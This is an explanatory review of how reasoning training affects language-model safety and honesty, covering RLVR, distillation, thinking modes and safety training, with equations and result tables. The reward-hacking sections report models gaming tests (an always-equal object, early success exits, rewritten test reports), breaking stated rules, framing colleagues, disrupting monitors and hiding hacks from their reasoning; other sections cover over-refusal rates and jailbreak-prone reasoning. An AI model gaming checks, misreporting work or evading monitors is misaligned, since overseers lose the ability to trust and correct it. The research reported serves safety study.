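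Distillation can also remove the words that express doubt. Kim, Luo and colleagues, in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied models that learn mathematics from a copy of themselves that has extra information in its prompt. Copies given more information expressed less uncertainty. The student learned to write shorter, more confident reasoning without the information that justified the confidence, and in some cases its accuracy fell.

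## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts, whereas distillation trains it on text that another model wrote. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and code, where a program can easily check answers.

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR weakens refusals. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) concluded from a proof and an experiment that it does not. But reinforcement learning was the only or last stage of reasoning training for two of the reasoning models that Yong and Bach found highly unsafe.

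### The objective and its optimum

RLVR maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; Y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[f(x,Y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *f* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, *D* is the set of training problems, π is the model in training, and π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the starting model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

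The most common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). As *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) describes it, the model attempts each problem several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes the model more likely to produce the attempts that scored above the average and less likely to produce the others. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the problem.

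To work out where this training leads, Cho and colleagues suppose that every reply follows one of a limited number of paths, for example refusing at once or working through the request step by step. On prompt *x*, path *r* has a fixed probability of success, *g<sub>x</sub>*(*r*), and a fixed probability of being safe, *s<sub>x</sub>*(*r*). Training changes only how often the model takes each path. The best possible model then takes path *r* with probability

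$$p^{*}(r \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\, e^{g_x(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. For any candidate distribution *q*, the objective on prompt *x* equals β log *Z*(*x*) − β *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*q* ‖ *p*\*). The first term doesn't depend on *q*, and the divergence is zero only when *q* = *p*\*.

The optimum therefore reweights paths that the starting model already takes, and a path with zero probability stays at zero. Chaudhry's results on a counting task with Qwen3-4B-Base largely fit this pattern. GRPO raised the model's success rate on a single random attempt from 42.5% to between 70.1% and 77.1%. But with 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the starting model solved 98.0% and the trained models about 96%.

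### How far safety can drift

Writing *w<sub>x</sub>*(*r*) = *e*<sup>*g<sub>x</sub>*(*r*)/β</sup> for the weight of each path, Cho and colleagues derive the change in the probability of a safe reply:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^{*}}[s_x] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[s_x] = \frac{\text{Cov}_{p_{\text{ref}}}(s_x, w_x)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[w_x]}$$

The paper states the result as an upper bound on the size of the drift, but its proof gives the drift's exact value, including its sign. Safety falls if unsafe paths tend to succeed more often than safe ones, and stays the same if safety and success are unrelated.

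In a simple example, a prompt has two paths, one always safe and one always unsafe. The starting model takes the safe path 90% of the time, but the unsafe path succeeds more often. The calculation below uses β = 0.5.

| Path | Probability before | Success | Weight | Probability × weight | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| Unsafe | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

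Training raises the overall success rate from 0.26 to 0.36 and lowers safety from 0.9 to about 0.73. If both paths succeeded equally often, their weights would be equal and cancel, and safety would stay at 0.9.

Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound. The drift can't exceed √χ², where χ² measures how far the path probabilities have moved:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_r p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\left(\frac{p^{*}(r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)} - 1\right)^2$$

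In the example the bound is 0.56, and the actual drift is 0.17.

The example uses a β of 0.5 for readability, but the values in the experiment were far smaller. Cho and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter models with β = 0.0001 and their 32-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001. At 0.001, a path that succeeds one percentage point more often than another gains a factor of *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, in relative odds. The optimum in the two-path example would put almost all its weight on the unsafe path. The worst-case bound would be 3, which is uninformative because a probability can change by at most 1. If models trained this way stay safe, the penalty is unlikely to be the main reason. A more likely reason is that training stops long before it reaches the optimum. Some developers drop the penalty altogether, as Chaudhry did by setting β to 0.

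### Harmful prompts that training never includes

The worked example is also unrealistic because the model trains on a prompt where an unsafe reply can earn a reward. Mathematics training contains no requests for help with a burglary. Cho and colleagues argue that this is why RLVR is safe. They reason that if the reward is zero outside the target task, success can't be correlated with safety there, so the covariance is zero and safety doesn't drift.

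That argument assumes the model can adjust its behaviour on each prompt separately. The proof splits the objective into a separate problem for every *x* and solves each alone. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that improves its algebra also changes its response to a request about burglary. The penalty does little to prevent this because it averages the divergence over the training problems only, so the model can diverge a long way on harmful prompts without being penalised. This kind of spillover weakened refusals in chat models after SFT on Alpaca and Dolly, and the theorem does not account for it.

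Reinforcement learning can damage an ability that the reward has nothing to do with. In a control run, Chaudhry gave each attempt a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and accuracy in mathematics fell from 67.3% to 47.7%. This was a single run with β = 0, where the theorem doesn't apply, and it didn't measure refusal. But it is a reason to doubt that an uncorrelated reward leaves behaviour unchanged in practice.

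### What the experiment found

The case for RLVR therefore rests on measurement. Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models and two SFT models with the models they were trained from. They used 1,418 harmful prompts from five test sets, 1,000 of them from BeaverTails, and a HarmBench classifier labelled each reply harmful or not. Relative to the starting models, the rate of harmful replies fell by an average of 3.2 points after RLVR (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1) and rose by an average of 24.8 points after SFT.

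The results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. The table combines the paper's results on the five sets, weighting each set by its number of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
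| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 |

The RLVR average is negative only because of the two models made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that already fulfilled most of the harmful requests. The other four RLVR models all became less safe, by an average of 2.4 points.

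Even the improvement in the mathematics base model may not be a gain in safety. On BeaverTails, training with REINFORCE++, an alternative to GRPO, cut the share of replies that the HarmBench classifier labeled harmful from 62.6% to 38.0%. But the average score from a second judge, which rates harmfulness from 0 to 4, fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. The HarmBench classifier is instructed not to count vague or very short replies as harmful, so the model may have become less specific without refusing more.

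The three runs on chat models matter most for a developer, because those models already had refusals that training could weaken. The shifts at 7 billion parameters are small. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the unsafe rate on BeaverTails rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. The standard errors are about one point each, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, and the second judge's average score also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. On the other four sets, the rate changed by at most 2.5 points. Cho and colleagues' pooled significance test could not detect the rise on BeaverTails because it combined all six RLVR models, and the large falls in the mathematics base model outweighed the rises elsewhere.

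RLVR still did much less damage than SFT from the same 32-billion-parameter starting point, but it also raised the model's scores much less. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, RLVR raised accuracy from 81.6% to 82.2%, while the SFT models reached 93.2% and 91.6%. On a 2024 competition test, RLVR raised it from 13.3% to 16.7%, or one more problem out of 30, while the SFT models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. A model that has hardly changed would be expected to keep most of its refusals.

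The RLVR runs with large reported gains in ability started from base models. Qwen2.5-7B went from 64.6% to 78.2% on MATH500, and the GRPO version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 63.6% to 80.2%. No mathematics run combined a large gain with a starting model that refused reliably, which is the case developers of reasoning assistants care about.

### The conflict with self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach's two models, UniReason and Nemotron, each had an unsafe rate of at least 60%. This experiment differs from Cho and colleagues' in almost every respect.

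| | Cho and colleagues | Yong and Bach |
|---|---|---|
| Models with an RL-only last stage | Six, from Qwen2.5 base and chat models of 7 and 32 billion parameters | UniReason (14 billion), from "Qwen3"; Nemotron (1.5 billion), from a distilled model |
| Harmful prompts | 1,418 from five sets | 313 from StrongREJECT |
| Prompt format | Plain headings, with the reply already begun by "Let's think step by step" | The settings each developer recommends |
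| Judge | HarmBench classifier, which disregards vague replies | GPT-5, which counts a single useful detail |
| Reasoning | Part of the reply | A trace of up to 500 tokens, then a separately judged answer |

Both experiments tested s1.1-32B, which fulfilled 44.1% of the prompts in Cho and colleagues' test and at least 60% in Yong and Bach's. Differences in prompts, judge and format therefore changed the rate by about 16 points or more on the same weights. The starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, differed in the opposite direction, fulfilling 9.8% of the prompts in Cho and colleagues' test and under 5% in Yong and Bach's. Cho and colleagues' fixed opening phrase may be one reason, since refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. When they tried a blank opening on their 32-billion-parameter RLVR model, its harmfulness scores changed.

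The 500-token limit on the trace could also affect the result. A model trained to reason for thousands of tokens may have to answer when its trace has covered possible excuses for the user but not whether to refuse. Yong and Bach didn't vary the limit in their main comparison, so the direction of any effect is unknown.

Measurement probably doesn't explain the whole conflict. UniReason's rate was at least 46 points higher than the rate for Cho and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter RLVR model. The starting model may account for much of the rest. Yong and Bach list UniReason's starting model only as "Qwen3", a name that covers both base and chat versions. If UniReason was trained from a base version, it never had the refusal training that their comparison implies it lost. Nemotron was trained from a distilled model, but Yong and Bach compare it with Qwen2.5-Instruct, the chat model two steps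 earlier in its lineage.

Neither experiment shows what long, successful RLVR training does to a chat model that refuses well. The results from chat models suggest that brief training weakens refusals slightly. The 60% figure does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning on refusals.

### The source of the text

RLVR should weaken refusals less than SFT on a teacher's answers does, if refusals are forgotten in the same way as other earlier learning. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that, across training methods and settings, forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence on the new task. Reinforcement learning tends to move the model less because it trains on text the model already produces. In the distillation controls, models trained on their own unaltered answers stayed almost as safe as before, which fits this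 account.

Research on models' internals is consistent with this. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on how the two methods change a network. In one analysis, SFT and distillation created a group of new attention heads (components that move information between tokens), while GRPO activated far fewer. But the survey also cites evidence that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's answers and can make it worse on questions unlike those in training, and harmful requests are very unlike mathematics problems.

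If RLVR is safer because the model trains on its own text, SFT on the model's own correct answers should be nearly as safe. *RL's Razor* also discusses a competing explanation, that reinforcement learning forgets less because it learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones. In that case, SFT on correct answers alone should do more harm than RLVR. Cho and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because their SFT models both trained on outside text and used the SFT objective.

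Chaudhry ran a controlled comparison of how two training methods affect ability. He trained the same base model on the same problems, with the same answer checker, using either GRPO or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and uses them for SFT. On problems that the base model could sometimes solve, GRPO reached 77.8% accuracy. Fine-tuning reached 66.9%, about the same as the base model before training. Repeating the fine-tuning with fresh samples from the updated model closed about 30% of the gap with GRPO.

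A safety version of this experiment would start from a reliable chat model and add harmful prompts to the test. It would also have to train both versions to the same accuracy, since an upgrade can look safe just because it taught the model nothing. Part of this comparison is possible with the released Olmo 3 checkpoints, some of which were trained with reinforcement learning alone.

### Rewards that can be gamed

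Breaking a rule often helps a model reach the right answer in tasks with tools, files or tests, but rarely in mathematics. The covariance in the drift equation therefore occurs in practice in tasks of the first kind.

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) deliberately built tasks with this conflict. The instructions stated the rules, and the model could always finish the job without breaking them, but some violation earned more reward than any honest strategy. In one task, the model had a limit on calls to an outside service, and exceeding it produced more genuine work. In another, it had to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B on these tasks with GRPO.

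After 128 updates, the model had learned to break the rule for profit in 97.9% of attempts on the service task, even though only a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict. In the repair task, its reported score approached the maximum while its actual repair work declined. Some violations appeared on tasks where the starting model had shown none. These are failures to follow stated rules, not to refuse harmful requests, but the repair task also involves dishonesty about the model's own work.

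Shen's remedy was to subtract a fixed penalty λ from the reward of any attempt that broke a rule. The compliant strategy becomes the best one when

$$\lambda > V_s^{*} - V_c^{*},$$

where *V<sub>s</sub>*\* is the best reward from a violation and *V<sub>c</sub>*\* the best reward within the rules. In the two-path example above, a penalty of 1 would cut the unsafe path's average reward from 0.8 to −0.2, and safety would rise from 0.9 to 0.95 instead of falling to 0.73.

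With λ = 1, the model gained ability and followed the rules at the same time. The benefit carried over to 32 new tasks whose requirements changed partway through. A model trained with the penalty finished 89.1% of them without a violation, compared with 53.1% for a model trained on task reward alone, and both did all of the required work. The penalty was only partly effective on a model that had already learned to cheat. It also requires a program that detects every violation, which is much easier to write for a constructed task than for a real one.

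### From cheating to wider misalignment

Reward hacking means getting a reward without doing the intended task. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that learned to hack the company's own coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Outsiders could not check this directly because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private.

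In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute published a reproduction with open models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on hard programming problems and left three loopholes in the tests. A program could pass by returning an object that compares as equal to everything, exiting with a success code before the tests ran, or altering the test report to read "passed".

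The models learned about the loopholes in one of two ways. In the prompted version, the prompt contained a description of the hacks, with a request not to use them. In the document version, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts that described the hacks, and the prompt left them out. Golechha and colleagues then looked for misaligned behaviour unrelated to the programming problems. The table gives an overall misalignment score and two of its parts for selected runs without a divergence penalty. The prompted rows come from the study's most misaligned runs.

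| Model | Source of the hacks | Overall score | Frames a colleague | Disrupts a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 3 7B, run 1 | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, run 2 | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 3 32B, run 1 | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 3 32B, run 2 | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

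All four models learned to hack in the prompted version at most penalty settings, but only the Olmo models did so in the document version. Misalignment appeared much less consistently than hacking. Golechha and colleagues trained control models in the same way with the loopholes closed, to separate the effect of hacking from that of reinforcement learning. In the document version, the larger Olmo model was clearly more misaligned than its control. The evidence for the smaller one is weaker, because its control had also become slightly more misaligned. When they combined documents and prompts, GPT-OSS 120B became less misaligned than before.

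The documents alone raised the misalignment scores of the larger Olmo model and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen in its own models. Some of the misalignment that seems to result from hacking may therefore come from training on documents about hacking.

The reproduction supports the limited conclusion that reward hacking can spread into dishonest behaviour, such as blaming a colleague, but whether it does depends on the model and on training details that nobody has identified. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their models may have only memorised three tricks, and that a greater variety of loopholes might have taught them to seek reward in general. They didn't test ordinary harmful requests, so their scores can't be compared with the unsafe rates above.

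Golechha and colleagues found an unexpected side effect of the divergence penalty when they compared runs with β = 0 and β = 0.02. The models hacked in both, but those trained with the penalty more often described an honest attempt in their reasoning and then used a hack they had not mentioned there. The models trained without it were more open about hacking and also more misaligned. The study included only two such comparisons, without repeated seeds. If the result holds, a penalty meant to keep a model close to its starting behaviour can also make its reasoning a less honest account of what it does.

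### Preventing reward hacking

Anthropic's 2025 study found three effective remedies: stopping the hacks, making safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt tells the model that hacking is acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn to think of itself as disobedient when it hacks. Golechha and colleagues could not clearly reproduce the benefit. They trained the smaller Olmo model with six versions of the prompt, and it learned to hack with all of them. It framed a colleague and disrupted a monitor most often when trained with inoculation prompts.

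*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* reports better results with Qwen3-4B in two settings. In one, the model could overwrite the tests for its code, and in the other, it earned part of its reward by flattering users in medical conversations. The remedies included inoculation prompting and penalties for attempts that were caught hacking. The best of them performed about as well as training on a version of the task without the loophole.

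The quality of the data used before reinforcement learning also matters. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) uses a number puzzle with both a test that the model can cheat and a separate check of whether the mathematics is right, so the researchers can count hacks exactly. When 1% of the distillation data contained hacking, the models learned to hack during SFT. Reinforcement learning then made them hack more, including on tasks beyond the original puzzle. A developer who distils from a teacher and then applies RLVR can therefore turn a rare fault in the teacher's answers into a common one in the student's.

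The role of reward hacking is harder to establish outside the laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic examined incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, and could not identify a single root cause. It found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in newer production models, which it thinks is probably due to updated training tasks. Its checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

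## Reasoning before the answer, with the weights unchanged

Yong and Bach measured unsafe rates of 60% or more, but those rates reflect both the changed weights and the writing of a reasoning trace. Hybrid models let the user switch the trace on or off, so researchers can use them to separate the two effects.

Turning reasoning off doesn't undo reasoning training, which may have changed the model's direct answers too. Comparing answers with and without a trace therefore measures only the effect of writing the trace.

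### Switching the trace on

Latif and colleagues ran Qwen3 models of four sizes in both modes, keeping the weights, precision and length limit the same within each pair. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the final answers. The last column covers only prompts that got a final answer in both modes.

| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Unsafe, thinking off | Unsafe, thinking on | Shift (points) | Shift, answered in both |
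|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% | +5.7 | +6.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.1 | +9.2 |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% | +2.5 | +3.2 |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 | +1.7 |

The rise was statistically significant at the three smaller sizes and just missed significance at the largest (p = 0.0535). The effect looks weaker in the two larger models, but they also ran at 4-bit precision, so size isn't the only difference.

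Counting harmful text in the trace as well gives larger increases, of 5.2 to 13.4 points, all significant. Part of this comes from the counting rule. A reply counts as unsafe if either the trace or the answer gives substantive help, so including the trace can only add cases when thinking is on, and changes nothing when thinking is off because there is no trace. For example, a model might work out how to carry out a burglary in its trace and then refuse in its answer. Companies that sell access to a model usually hide its trace, but anyone who runs an open model can read all of it.

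The gap can be much wider on harder prompts. *One Model, Two Modes* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three hybrid models that accept images as well as text. On 384 difficult harmful requests, thinking raised the unsafe rate by 14.3 to 21.8 points. The rounded figures below, calculated from the paper's published scores, show how often each mode refused harmless requests that merely look suspicious.

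| Model | Unsafe rate, off | Unsafe rate, on | Over-refusal, off | Over-refusal, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 35% | 55% | 13% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 54% | 16% | 2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 50% | 16% | 6% |

Thinking mainly lowered these models' threshold for answering, which made them more willing to answer both kinds of request. Du and colleagues' *K*, which measures how well a model tells the two kinds apart, also rose in all three models, for example from about 2.5 to 3.0 in Qwen3.5-4B.

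*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found a similar trade-off in text models. The study gave four reasoning models 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts, sampled 32 replies to each prompt with and without thinking, and took the majority outcome. Depending on the model and the prompt set, 70 to 97% of prompts kept the same outcome. Where outcomes changed, thinking tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more compliant, and GPT-OSS-20B less compliant. No model improved on both sets. Only Qwen3 has a built-in way to turn thinking off, so the other three had to answer in an unfamiliar format, which may have affected their results.

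Thinking also does not reliably correct other lapses of judgement. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B overlooked invalid numbers and gave credit to sources whose methods sounded rigorous, whether thinking was on or off.

### The refusal cliff

One explanation for unsafe answers after a trace is that the model is set to refuse while it reasons and loses that intention at the last moment. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, looked for this with a linear probe. From the activations *h<sub>j</sub>* at token *j*, the probe estimates the probability of a refusal,

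$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(W^{\top} h_j + b),$$

where *W* and *b* are fitted numbers and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They fitted it on 256 examples and then applied it at every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace.

In poorly aligned models, the score rose as the model read and reasoned about a harmful request, then levelled off at about the same height as in safer models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the reasoning trace. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. When they cut the trace short and made the model answer early, the cliff shrank and refusals increased. Safer models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and a thinking version of Qwen3, had little or no cliff.

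The closing markers are the same in every reply, so any difference at that point must come from information in earlier text, which attention heads carry forward. Yin and colleagues applied the probe to each head's output separately and found that a small share of heads worked strongly against refusal. Switching off the 3% with the strongest effect brought the unsafe rate below 10%. They don't recommend this as a repair, because the same heads may serve other purposes and models can partly compensate.

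To fix this, they propose choosing training data by the size of the cliff. For each harmful prompt, they subtracted the final refusal score from its highest level during the trace, then trained on the 700 prompts with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's unsafe rate on JailbreakBench fell from 32.0% to 5.0%, compared with 2.5% after training on the full set. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 1.0 point, compared with 2.0 after training on the full set. But the main comparison doesn't include a random sample of 700 prompts, and Yong and Bach needed only 50 examples for a similar repair, so choosing by the cliff may not matter much.

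The probe may also be detecting harm rather than refusal, because its examples of refusal all came from harmful requests and its examples of compliance from ordinary conversations. The high level during the trace may then mean only that the model recognises the request as harmful, which other models do while complying. The cliff can't explain every loss either. Yin and colleagues found almost no cliff in their Qwen3 model, yet thinking raised the unsafe rate in the Qwen3 models that Latif and colleagues tested.

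### How early the decision comes

Other evidence puts the decision much earlier. Ri and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the first token of the trace to predict whether each model would eventually refuse or answer. The probes scored 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first word alone barely predicted the outcome. When the researchers cut each trace off after 20% of its length and sampled eight answers from it, the eight nearly always agreed.

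Many reasoning traces look more deliberative than they are. Between 15 and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but 71 to 92% of those switches had no significant effect on the answer.

The reasoning trace still matters for borderline prompts. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and sampled five answers from each trace. Answers from the same trace varied much less than answers from different traces. They then selected prompts where the outcome depended almost entirely on the trace, and regenerated the rest of the reply from successive points.

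In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of the reasoning trace often determined whether the model complied. One prompt asked for instructions on identity theft. When the trace opened with the model trying to figure out how someone might do it, the model complied in nearly all of 15 attempts. It refused every time when the trace opened by noting that someone was asking how to do it. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined gradually over the trace.

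These findings are compatible. Most prompts aren't borderline, and for them the model's state before the trace predicts the result. For the rest, the opening of a distilled model's trace affects the result much as the opening of a chat model's reply does. However, refusal is less concentrated in a single direction in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction worked less reliably than in chat models and typically lowered performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%.

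### Training a model to reason about safety

Unlike the distilled models, GPT-OSS-20B was trained to reason about safety rules. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced this method, which OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models. It starts with a written policy for each category of risk. A reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant policy, then writes a trace and an answer. A judge model discards unsafe examples. SFT then uses the prompt, trace and answer without the policy, so the trained model has to recall the rules itself. Reinforcement learning follows, with a judge that is given the policy.

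OpenAI reported that its o1 models were better than GPT-4o and other leading models at refusing jailbreak prompts while still answering harmless ones. This was important early evidence that reasoning can improve safety, but o1 and GPT-4o also differ in many other ways.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, ran a closer comparison with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained one version to reason before answering and another to answer directly, with the same prompts, rewards and amount of computation. They repeated this with five mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts, then tested refusal under four kinds of attack and over-refusal on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The reasoning version had the better trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

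Reasoning alone was not enough, since reinforcement learning without traces beat supervised fine-tuning on traces from DeepSeek-R1. When the reinforcement learning used only harmful prompts, the model could earn full reward by refusing everything, and its traces got shorter. Adding harmless prompts, with a separate reward for helpful answers, prevented this. The result comes from one small model, but it is the most direct evidence that a trace can help when the model is trained to use it well.

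Learned safety reasoning can also leave old behaviour in place. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small chat models on safety traces from seven larger reasoning models. For many of the harmful prompts that a trained model had answered unsafely, more than half of its replies were safe when it tried the prompt eight more times. The unsafe replies were also closer than the safe ones to what the model would have produced before the training. The paper tested a method that generates eight replies and selects the one whose activations least resemble the original model's. This reduced unsafe rates by 28 to 35% on average across three tests, but it also lowered scores in mathematics by about 8% and in general knowledge by about 11%.

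Ri and colleagues are more pessimistic about open methods. They tested six kinds of safety training. One of them, STAR-1, supplies traces from outside the model. Another, *ThinkSafe* (2026), instructs a model to refuse harmful prompts and then trains it on the reasoning it writes in response. The table adds *K*, calculated from their rates.

| Model | Training | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal | *K* |
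|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 26.5% | 44.9% | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | STAR-1 | 71.7% | 14.8% | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ThinkSafe | 18.8% | 52.3% | 1.4 |

The unsafe rates are high because Ri and colleagues chose hard prompts. Most of the movement is along the trade-off, as they argue. But *K* falls in both models after training on outside traces and rises slightly after training on the model's own traces. This fits the advantage of self-written text in distillation and reinforcement learning.

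### From refusals to safe completions

Deliberative alignment at first taught models to decide between complying and refusing, which made the decision sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave full details when asked for the current and wiring needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused when the same question was worded to sound slightly more suspicious.

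Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method OpenAI used next, for GPT-5. The model can answer fully, give general information without usable detail, or refuse and suggest alternatives. In reinforcement learning, reply *i* earns

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i,$$

where *h<sub>i</sub>* is its helpfulness and *s<sub>i</sub>* its compliance with the policy, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal earns little, and a useful alternative earns more.

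OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise matched reasoning models, using about 9,000 prompts sampled from ChatGPT. Safe-completion training improved safety on requests that could serve good or bad purposes and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. Among safe replies to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. Both models reasoned before answering, so the gain came from changing what the training rewarded. Counting refusals would miss this gain because many of the safer replies aren't refusals.

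### What decides the direction

Whether reasoning makes a model more or less cautious depends mainly on what training taught it to do with its trace. In mathematics and code, every prompt should be answered, and the model uses its trace to find the answer. Models that learned to reason mostly on such problems tend to become more compliant when they think, and self-jailbreaking is the extreme case. GPT-OSS-20B, which learned to check requests against a policy, was the only model in Ri and colleagues' comparison that became more cautious when it thought. Training it on STAR-1's safety traces nearly tripled its unsafe rate, so even safety data can make a model less safe if it replaces reasoning that already worked.

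Wang and colleagues trained their three hybrid models with reinforcement learning in both modes at once, penalising harmful traces even when the answer was safe and rewarding answers to harmless requests. This shrank the gap between the modes on the hard prompts from 14.3–21.8 points to 2.8–3.8. The share of harmful requests that got a safe answer in both modes rose by 24 to 32 points, while the share of suspicious-looking harmless requests that both modes answered fell by 5 to 8 points. In the smaller Qwen model, training only the thinking mode gave a worse balance between these two measures than training both modes.

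A safety test in one mode is weak evidence about safety in the other. Before this training, 25 to 31% of the hard harmful requests got a safe answer in one mode and an unsafe answer in the other.

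## Honesty after reasoning training

Reasoning training also changes how often a model admits that it doesn't know something. It can strengthen or weaken refusals, but the usual reward encourages the model to answer rather than admit it doesn't know.

### Why guessing pays

RLVR usually gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. If a model has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing is therefore the better choice even when *p* is only 5%. Over 100 such questions, it earns about 5 points, and no points are deducted for the other 95 or so answers.

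Suppose a model in GRPO training attempts one of these questions eight times. One attempt is a lucky guess, six are wrong, and one is "I don't know". GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the lucky guess about +2.6 and each of the other seven about −0.4. The update therefore discourages the honest reply as much as the errors. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being a lucky guess, about a third of such groups contain one. In the other groups every reward is 0, so the rewards don't make abstention more likely again.

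A different reward moves the threshold. If a wrong answer costs *c* points and abstaining earns *a*, guessing pays when

$$p - c(1-p) > a, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{a+c}{1+c}.$$

| Reward for "I don't know" (*a*) | Penalty for a wrong answer (*c*) | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 60% |
| 0 | 3 | 75% |

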